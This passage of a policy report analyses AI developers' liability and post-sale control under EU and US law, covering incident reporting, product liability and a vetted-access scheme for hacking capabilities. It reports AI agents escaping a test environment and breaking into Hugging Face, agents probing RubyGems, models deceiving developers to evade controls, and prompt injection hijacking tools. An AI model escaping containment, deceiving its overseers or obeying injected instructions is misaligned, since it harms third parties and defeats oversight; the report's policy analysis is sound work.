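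Those duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of that part of the Act, defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the Code of Practice, the EU's detailed compliance guide, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

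The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the English text, commits signatories to "appropriate" monitoring after release and suggests methods, such as:

- collecting complaints from end users and offering anonymous reporting channels;
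- paying people who find faults;
- searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model;
- analysing records of the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy;
- gathering information about customers who break the rules on use.

The developer of an open-weight model can do several of these things, such as searching public forums, without access to anyone's copy. The developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for what they publish.

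Signatories that sell their own AI products must monitor the model inside them, but the chapter has no matching commitment for products that customers build. Anthropic therefore has to monitor Claude in its own app, but it has more discretion over how closely to watch an API customer such as the dating studio. Under another part of the Act, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people that they are talking to AI since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The company that provides the chatbot is responsible for this, so if the studio had served Europeans after that date, the studio rather than Anthropic would have broken the law by hiding the AI.

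California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. It puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. If a developer commits in its framework to vetting customers for a dangerous capability, the state can fine it if it stops doing so. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, largely follows California's law. The version that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not.

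### Reporting incidents

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since joined them.

| | EU, under the Code of Practice | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where relevant | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
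| Deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

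The developer's first report to the EU covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer has done about it. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, so the EU's penalties are a much stronger deterrent than either state's.

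The EU's rules also cover more kinds of misuse than California's. California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and a person is hurt or killed; a catastrophic risk comes about; the developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed; or a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

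None of the misuse that Anthropic described in its 2026 report seems to meet that definition. The dating scheme involved no injuries, and the extortionists who attacked a French retail chain did serious damage, but probably far less than $1 billion. Under the EU Code, though, that attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, so Anthropic would have to report it within five days of learning of Claude's part in it. It is less clear whether the Code covers the dating scheme, because "serious harm to property" might not include money that thousands of people lost in small amounts.

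The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that does not look for misuse has less to report. US law on child sexual abuse images has the same gap, because an online service must report apparent cases it knows of, but the statute does not require it to search for them. The EU, however, pairs its reporting rule with a duty to monitor.

In September 2026, security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to the researchers, the agents tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report. OpenAI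 did report a more serious case from July, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Euractiv suggested that the company may be reading the reporting duty narrowly.

The Act's wording allows this reading. It defines a serious incident as a fault in an "AI system" that leads to death or serious injury, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. A break-in qualifies only if it causes one of these harms. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but only for developers that follow it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

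The Commission has offered limited help. Its draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission (2025)) covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants, and expressly excludes general-purpose models. For those models, it has published a reporting template. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as with data breach reports under EU privacy law. This should make developers more willing to report borderline cases, although the firm doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

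Business customers will eventually have reporting duties too. Under the rule set out in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The rule will have little effect until the EU's duties for those systems begin, which the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the rules for general-purpose models. So for at least another year, a model's developer will have clearer reporting duties than a company that builds a hiring tool on the model.

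None of these laws requires a developer to tell victims, so Anthropic could comply with all of them without telling the dating scheme's victims about the fraud.

### How the EU enforces its rules

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

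OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

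Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those cases, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The answer matters a great deal for accidents inside a laboratory but less for misuse by customers, nearly all of which happens after release.

Staffing may be a bigger constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's lead drafters wanted 100 people in the safety unit, and a Pour Demain report recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 cannot check the millions of accounts that Anthropic alone bans each year, so it will have to rely largely on developers' own reports.

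### Taking a model off the market

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can go beyond asking for information and request that a developer restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses. In September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that it could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet.

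Signatories of the Code also have to act without waiting for an order. If a signatory finds that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must reduce them and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is the closest the EU comes to requiring control over customers. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code mentions limiting access to vetted users only as one example of a safeguard, so a signatory could choose better filters instead. The FDA, by contrast, can require a drug company to certify every pharmacy.

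The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw AI models, using a law that Congress did not write for AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

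A developer can do little to prepare for such an order. The FDA publishes the conditions of each drug programme, and its advisers debate them in public before the agency changes them. But in early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The episode shows that the US government can already remove a hosted model from the market quickly without a new statute. Customers who had built products on the two models had no published rule that would have let them predict the interruption.

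Three proposals in Congress would give federal control a clearer legal basis. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form, so the power to block a model would do most of the work.
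- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Despite the name, its main control comes before the sale.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

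The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to a post-sale duty, because it would apply for as long as a model is in use. It would suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in, but it would probably not cover the dating scheme, in which Claude did what the studio wanted. None of the three proposals includes customer checks among its main provisions.

### The duty to warn

US courts can impose a post-sale duty without an AI statute. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, described one in section 10 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The Restatement is not itself law, and some states do not recognise the duty, but many courts do. A seller can be liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so, which depends on four conditions:

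1. the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property;
2. the seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume they do not know of the risk;
3. a warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
4. the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A developer that discovers a flaw in its model could easily meet these conditions for toymakers, since it has their email addresses. The conditions are harder to meet for children and parents, because the developer sees only the toymaker's account.

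In the dating scheme, Anthropic could not identify the victims, whose only link to Anthropic was the studio defrauding them. In principle, a developer in that position could make the model reveal that it is an AI, since the model writes every message. But Anthropic lost that way of reaching the victims when it banned the studio's accounts.

Section 11 of the Restatement adds that a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless a government orders a recall, though a seller that starts one voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care. This rule fits hosted models badly because a developer that leaves a faulty model running keeps supplying it, while a carmaker that declines to recall a car only leaves it on the road. A court could reasonably treat each answer from a hosted model as a new supply and apply the ordinary rules on selling a defective product, which are stricter than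 the post-sale rules. The traditional rule makes more sense for open weights.

### Is an AI app a product?

Product liability covers only products, and courts have often doubted that software is one. In the best-known AI case on the question, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

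Judge Conway allowed claims against Google too, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component and helped build it into the app. A developer that only sells standard API access has a better defence, since it takes no part in designing the customer's product. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep developers out of customers' design choices, even when a developer's advice would make the product safer.

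The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling, and it does not bind other judges. The ruling also concerned a finished app, and a court could still decide that the general-purpose model inside an app is a service.

The Future of Life Institute's model state bill would settle that question by classifying frontier models as products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would similarly let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. A narrower California law, AB 316, has applied since January 2026. It stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

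California is also testing what existing law requires. It sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

### Control after sale in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers reach through the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. A person who suffers harm has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link.

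Under the old directive, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer therefore has a continuing reason to repair a hosted model, because it can be liable for a safety fault it leaves in place, even if nobody knew of the fault when sales began.

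Suppose a talking toy that runs on a hosted model tells a child how to light a match, and the child is burned. The parents could sue the toymaker, or the importer if the toymaker is outside the EU. They could also sue the developer as the maker of a defective component, though the developer might argue that the toymaker's instructions caused the fault. A manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink if a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a security flaw, also contributed to the harm.

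The directive would not compensate most victims of the dating scheme. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and loss of personal data, but not money that someone spends because of a lie. US product liability generally excludes purely financial losses too. Fraud victims can sue the fraudster, but have much weaker claims against the developer whose model the fraudster used.

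The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights as part of its business would probably not qualify. But once someone else runs a copy, the company has a good argument that it no longer controls that copy and is not responsible for defects that arise later.

### Strict liability

Even if the law treats a model as a product, in most US states a person who claims that its design was defective has to show something close to carelessness, often by pointing to a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. Some lawyers want a stricter rule for advanced AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that building and deploying such systems is abnormally dangerous, and that developers should be strictly liable for the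 resulting harm, however careful they were.

The case for strict liability rests on precautions that courts tend to overlook. Suppose a new way of detecting misuse costs $10 million and would prevent $15 million of expected harm. If no competitor uses it, a court is unlikely to call a developer careless for going without, so under a negligence rule the developer saves $10 million by doing nothing. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, so it would save $5 million by adopting the method. The same reasoning applies to decisions to release a model or keep selling it, which courts seldom examine when they ask whether a company took reasonable care.

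The main economic objection to strict liability is that developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. If a model would cause $50 million of harm and bring its developer $30 million in profit, strict liability would keep it off the market. That would be a mistake if the model were also worth $100 million to its users beyond what they pay. Similarly, a drug company that had to pay for every side effect might not sell a drug that patients need.

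Strict liability also faces legal objections. Under US tort law, an activity counts as abnormally dangerous only if it carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. More than a billion people use AI, but arguably the relevant activity is training frontier models, which only a few companies do, much as many people live in buildings but few blast rock to build them. The risk condition is harder to meet for an ordinary chatbot than for a model that can help design a pathogen, so a court might apply strict liability to a few dangerous capabilities and not to a whole model.

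Strict liability also gives a weaker incentive when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay, since bankruptcy caps the loss. Weil proposes requiring insurance and allowing punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe. Insurers would then have a reason to ask about customer checks, as they ask building owners about sprinklers, but they have little past data for setting prices.

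A strict rule would also have to settle who pays when a customer deliberately misuses the model. Making developers liable for every crime a customer commits would give them a strong reason to vet customers, but also to refuse small or unfamiliar ones. Ending their liability whenever a customer commits a crime would exclude most of the misuse that Anthropic reported in 2026. The choice is harder for models with open weights. If liability ended when a developer gave up control of the model, developers would have a reason to give up control. If it continued, they would be liable for copies from which strangers had removed the safeguards, and few companies would publish weights on those terms.

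## Who should be responsible: the developer, the business customer or the user?

When a talking toy tells a child where to find matches, at least three parties could have prevented it. The developer could have trained the model differently, the toymaker could have added a filter, and the parents could have listened in. A law can put the duty on any one of them or divide it among them. The isotretinoin programme divides it: the manufacturers pay for the database, the doctor orders the pregnancy test, and the pharmacist asks for the authorisation number.

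### The cheapest way to avoid harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a test for choosing who should be responsible. He argued that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It can do this by making the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could avoid an accident most cheaply, pay for it. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, and otherwise pay for the harm.

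Suppose 200 toymakers use the same model, which has two faults. Each fault would cause $2 million of harm if nobody did anything. The table gives invented figures for what each party would have to spend to prevent that harm.

| Who acts | Safety filters weaken in long conversations | The model explains how to light a match |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $300,000 to repair the model | $5 million, mostly because campers and chemistry teachers would lose useful answers |
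| The 200 toymakers | $1 million, or $5,000 each | $1 million, or $5,000 each |
| 400,000 families | $8 million, or $20 each in extra supervision | $8 million, or $20 each in extra supervision |

The developer should repair the weakening filters, and the toymakers should block talk of matches. Neither fault justifies the burden of constant supervision by parents. The party that can most easily prevent the harm differs between the two faults, although the companies and the toy are the same.

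If the developer and the toymakers could bargain easily, it would matter less where the law put the burden, because the toymakers would pay the developer to make the cheap repair. Dean Ball relies on this kind of bargaining in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, where he suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each business customer that divides the foreseeable risks. A hospital might get less generous terms than a florist, and the AI company would get protection from lawsuits.

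A reader objected that the main question is what a careless developer owes an injured person who never signed a contract. Ball's contracts could provide for bystanders, but neither party has much reason to negotiate on their behalf. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms, which would help, and he accepts that contracts alone would not cover catastrophes.

Courts rarely have figures like those in the table, and judges can disagree about who the cheapest avoider is. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, wants courts to ask whether the developer or the user was better placed to prevent the harm. She describes *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a 2019 US Supreme Court case about equipment, such as pumps and turbines, to which other companies' asbestos parts were later added. The majority and the dissent both used Calabresi's cheapest-avoider idea to decide who should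 have warned the users. Six justices chose the equipment's manufacturer, and three chose the manufacturer of the parts. The majority also limited the duty to warn to equipment that required such a part. An AI model doesn't require a customer who commits fraud, so a similar limit would probably exclude developers from responsibility for a customer's fraud.

### The case for the developer

One repair by the developer reaches every customer. A Microsoft service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, according to Williams and colleagues. If the developer did not repair a flaw, each of them would have to find it and work around it, and many could not. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that small companies selling directly to the public may lack the power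 or access to fix such problems.

A business customer may not be able to find out what went wrong. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, settings or retrieved documents that shaped a particular result. A law that requires the customer to explain a decision therefore achieves little unless the developer has to supply the missing evidence.

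End users are in an even weaker position. Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that consumers do not respond reliably to the threat of bearing their own losses, partly because of cognitive biases. He would make manufacturers and the companies that deploy AI pay for physical injuries regardless of fault.

Developers also profit from the use of their models. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives four grounds for assigning duties: benefit, control over the relevant part of the system, the ability to foresee the harm, and the capability to prevent it. When the fault is in the model itself, all four support assigning the duty to the developer. Benefit is the weakest of the four as a reason to make a developer police its customers, since they profit too. It is a better reason to make a company contribute to a fund, as in an EPR scheme, because a company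 can profit from a product without knowing how to make it safer.

### The case against

The business customer usually knows the setting better than the developer does. A hospital can foresee that its doctors will rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool and can train them, whereas the developer cannot observe how every hospital uses it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a customised model's output as the joint work of the developer and the company that customised it. They conclude that the developer should generally not be responsible for risks that arise only from the customer's use, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.

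Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, goes further and would attach liability only to particular applications, not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should bear no liability for misuse indefensible. Ng's rule works well for the matches but fails for the weakening filters, because it would make 200 toymakers responsible for a fault that only the developer can repair.

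Sellers of general tools do not usually have to police their buyers. US courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have driving licences. The comparison is weaker for a hosted model, because a dealer usually cannot see how a car is used after the sale, while the developer processes every request. Courts also expect more of anyone who holds something exceptionally dangerous. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that those who keep anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. That ruling supports a duty on developers to guard a few capabilities, such as help with pathogens, much more than it supports a duty to watch all customers for any wrongdoing.

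A general duty would also give a handful of companies power over lawful activity. Williams and colleagues warn that rules on developers could encourage widespread surveillance, including long storage of conversations, and could lead developers to forbid modifications outright. Some developers also compete with the customers they would be monitoring.

Developers could become too cautious as well. Ramakrishnan considers a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer had to pay whenever somebody used an answer to harm themselves, the model would probably refuse far more often than is good for everyone else. Limiting the duty to a short list of grave dangers reduces both problems, since most customers' work would never involve those dangers.

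### Products liability or negligence?

Lawyers who agree that developers should be liable for some harms disagree about which legal rule should apply. Sharkey favours products liability, under which a court asks whether the product was defective. Ramakrishnan would develop the law of negligence, under which a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. The two are close in practice because, as Sharkey points out, US courts already judge a product's design by a test much like negligence.

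Products liability and negligence law differ in what they cover. Products liability applies only to products that a company sells or distributes commercially. It would therefore not apply to a model that an employee stole from the developer's servers, and probably not to one that the developer gave away for no business reason. Negligence law can cover both, but it seldom compensates purely financial losses, so someone cheated by a faulty AI sales agent might recover nothing. Ramakrishnan would close that gap by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

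The dating scheme that ran on Claude would be a difficult case for his proposal. Claude wrote the false messages, but the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app. A person who wrote the same messages believing both sides were playing a game would not be committing fraud.

Sharkey thinks lawsuits bring out information about new risks until regulators know enough to write rules. She compares this with drugs, whose side effects often become clear only after millions of people take them. Ramakrishnan agrees that plaintiffs uncover evidence, but he fears that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating their own models and publishing the results. This is a serious concern because much of the public evidence on misuse comes from developers. He therefore wants a regulator or independent experts to check developers before harm happens.

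*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) relies less on one body of law than Sharkey's earlier work. It recommends different rules for different harms, including negligence for some.

### A criminal with a hosted model

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice uses the lessons to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The novice's lessons look like any other student's, so closer monitoring would not have helped the developer prevent the theft. Making the developer pay for the loss would raise the price of every lesson and prevent almost no thefts, so the thief alone should be responsible.

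The extortionists who used Claude to attack a French retail chain present a different problem, because Anthropic's computers processed parts of the attack itself. The extortionists used a stolen API key, and the company that lost it could have guarded it better or noticed the extra traffic. The extortionists could have avoided the harm at no cost by not attacking, but the threat of damages does little to deter criminals who hide their identities. Logue therefore looks for the cheapest avoider among the parties that the law can deter, which excludes the extortionists.

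Under Teichmann's four principles, Anthropic is mainly responsible for detecting the attack. It controls access to the model, knows that keys get stolen, charges for the traffic and employs people who can recognise a break-in. A duty to stop every attack would be unreasonable, since the break-ins took only hours. But the attackers used the key for about three weeks, and a duty to look for patterns of misuse and act quickly could have shortened that.

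Moving the whole duty to business customers would fail when the customer is the criminal. In the dating scheme, the studio that committed the fraud would have been responsible for preventing it.

### A company whose own tool is hijacked

Criminals can also turn a company's own AI tool against it. In Hyperdimensional, Ball asks whether the tool's user should always be held responsible when such an attack costs an outsider money.

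In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that an AI tool reads, and the model follows them as though they came from the tool's owner. Suppose a cryptocurrency exchange loses depositors' money this way through a tool built on a hosted model. Checking customers' identities would not have prevented the loss, because the requests came from a genuine customer with a valid key. The developer can train its model to resist hidden instructions, which protects all its customers, but it cannot promise that the model will never follow them.

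The exchange decides what the tool can do. If the tool can read messages but cannot move money, an attacker who hijacks it still has to get past other defences. Requiring two employees to approve large transfers would also cost little compared with a large theft. The exchange can therefore prevent most of the loss more cheaply than anyone else, although the developer is better placed to make the model harder to fool.

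The exchange's depositors have a contract with the exchange and usually none with the developer. It makes sense for the exchange to compensate them first, because that gives it a reason to limit the tool's powers. It could then claim from the developer if a weakness that the developer knew about and did not disclose contributed to the loss. To do so, it would need to know which version of the model was running and what the tool had read, details that Piernot says companies often fail to record. A modest duty on the developer to warn customers about known weaknesses would help, as would one to keep a record of model versions.

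### A modified open-weight model

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, a hobbyist removes the safeguards and uploads the result, and a stranger uses that copy to write malware. The developer cannot stop the stranger by closing an account. Teichmann, following the logic of the EU's AI Act, concludes that once weights are freely available, the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model. In this case that is the stranger, who is plainly guilty but may be impossible to find.

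The hobbyist is harder to place. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches to people who modify models.

- Regulating them directly lets an authority step in when someone makes a model more dangerous. But Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified, and most of the people behind them could not afford much paperwork.
- Regulating the original developers keeps the number of regulated companies small. It also leaves a loophole, because a developer barred from training on dangerous data could have a subsidiary do it.
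- Relying on tort law and voluntary guidance avoids new rules, but courts move slowly and injured people may struggle to prove who caused the harm.

One proposal is to issue guidance now, set rules for the original developers, and later, if modified models cause enough harm, place narrow duties on some of the people who modify them. Those duties would apply if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to expect an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register and show that the risk had not become unacceptable, or that other measures controlled it.

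The hobbyist meets those conditions, so the rule covers the right person. However, it would work badly against someone using a pseudonym, though it would work well against a company with a known address. It could also miss accidents, since researchers have found that further training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

Hacker and Holweg would treat a company that substantially modifies a model as the manufacturer of a new product. They judge whether a modification is substantial by combining the computing power used with an assessment of the added risks. They also suggest testing an unmodified copy of the model. If it does not produce the harmful output, the fault probably lies in the modification. This is a good way to trace accidental faults, but it would nearly always clear the original developer when someone has deliberately removed the safeguards. The unmodified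 model would refuse to write malware, for example, even if its safeguards were easy to remove.

### Would a duty to control use ban open weights?

Supporters of open models can argue that a duty to control use amounts to a ban on releasing them, because developers cannot control copies on other people's computers. Society would then lose the benefits of open release, including safety research by outsiders and less concentration of power in a few companies. This objection succeeds against any law that puts the same duties on hosted and open models.

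The law can place the duty before release, while the developer still controls the model. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law could apply to a developer that published a model without testing it adequately, even if the harm came later from someone else's copy. Williams and colleagues propose that developers consider, before release, how other people might modify the model. For example, a developer could try to remove the model's safeguards and then test the modified version.

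Pre-release tests for dangerous abilities need a wide margin, because a model that falls just short of such an ability on release day may gain it soon afterwards. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap ways to improve a finished model. Most of these methods raised the model's scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and any further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

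Most models would pass, and their developers could publish them. For a model that stayed dangerous, the duty would amount to a ban, and supporters of the duty should say so. Whether such a ban is justified depends on what people can already download. Ramakrishnan suggests that publishing a model with strong hacking skills may be reasonable once many similar models exist, because defenders could gain more from it than attackers. That condition is becoming easier to meet, since attackers can already download such models. The argument would be much weaker for the first open model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing software.

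## How could a restricted-distribution programme for AI be designed?

A developer that hosts its model can reserve a dangerous capability for approved customers instead of selling it to everyone or removing it, as the iPLEDGE programme reserves the drug isotretinoin for patients who meet its conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for hacking and biology under rules they wrote themselves. Lawmakers who wanted to require it would have to decide which capabilities to restrict and what to check, and drug programmes are a useful guide to those decisions only where AI resembles a drug.

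### How far AI resembles a drug

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list the conditions that make drug regulation workable. A drug is a molecule, so regulators can say exactly what the product is. They know most of what can go wrong and can measure it. A manageable number of companies make drugs, and doctors enforce much of the system in their ordinary work. Advanced AI lacks most of these conditions, partly because a customer can change a model's risks by training it further or building software around it. The paper is about approval before sale, but restricted distribution depends on several of the same conditions.

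| What iPLEDGE relies on | A general-purpose model as a whole | Advanced hacking ability in a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| One specific harm: damage to a fetus | No. The harms range from fraud to epidemics | Mostly. The harm is a break-in without permission, though its consequences vary |
| A test of safe use: the pregnancy test | No | Partly. The owner of a network can confirm that it agreed to an attack, but the tester may go further than agreed |
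| Licensed gatekeepers: doctors and pharmacists | No | Weakly. Testers can earn certificates, but most have no licence to lose |
| A countable supply: 30 days of capsules | Partly. Developers can count requests, but the number is a poor guide to risk | Yes for users and sessions, no for the attack code they take away |
| Few substitutes | No | For some months, until downloadable models catch up |
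| A user who wants the safe outcome | Usually, but much of the harm falls on other people | Yes for a defender, no for a thief |

Limiting the programme to hacking gives it a definite harm to address and lets somebody check whether the network's owner agreed to it, whereas a programme for every use of a model would have nothing definite to check.

The main difference between hacking and isotretinoin is what the user wants. Few patients want to expose a fetus to the drug, so iPLEDGE could rely heavily on their own reports, though some still faked home pregnancy tests. A person who wants to extort money from a hospital has a much stronger reason to lie. An AI programme should therefore seek confirmation from whoever would be harmed.

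Nobody can ask the future victims of an epidemic who should have access to advanced biological capabilities, but some researchers are already vetted. US laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff must pass an FBI check. A restricted-distribution programme could build on those registrations, though it would need another way to admit the many researchers who never handle such pathogens.

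The programme also needs a definition of the capability it restricts. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may impose the strictest elements only on a drug that it would otherwise refuse to approve or would withdraw. Lawmakers could apply the same test to AI and restrict only capabilities that the developer would otherwise have to remove. That would cover a model's ability to break into well-defended networks without human help, but not help with ordinary programming, although criminals can use that too.

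### A worked programme for hacking

Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that AI companies should not decide privately who gets early access to models with strong hacking skills. They want a public framework to settle who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and who writes the rules. Comcast runs large networks and would like to be eligible, but these are the right questions to settle.

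Developers could pay for an independent registry that checks people and permissions, while each developer continues to screen its own requests. The programme would cover writing a working attack on a flaw that most owners have not yet fixed, and attacking a live system. Anyone could still ask a model to check their own code, explain a published flaw or write a fix.

A hospital now hires a six-person testing firm to try to break into its network over two weeks.

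1. The firm registers for a year. It supplies company records, its testers' identity documents and evidence of past work, such as an accreditation or client references.
2. Each tester gets a personal login protected by a physical security key, so a thief who steals the firm's API key cannot reach the restricted capability.
3. The firm and the hospital separately enter the dates and the network addresses. If the entries differ, the registry issues nothing, much as iPLEDGE blocks a prescription when patient and doctor name different contraception.
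4. The registry calls the hospital on a publicly listed number to confirm that whoever made the entry had the authority to do so. Otherwise a criminal could answer on the hospital's behalf.
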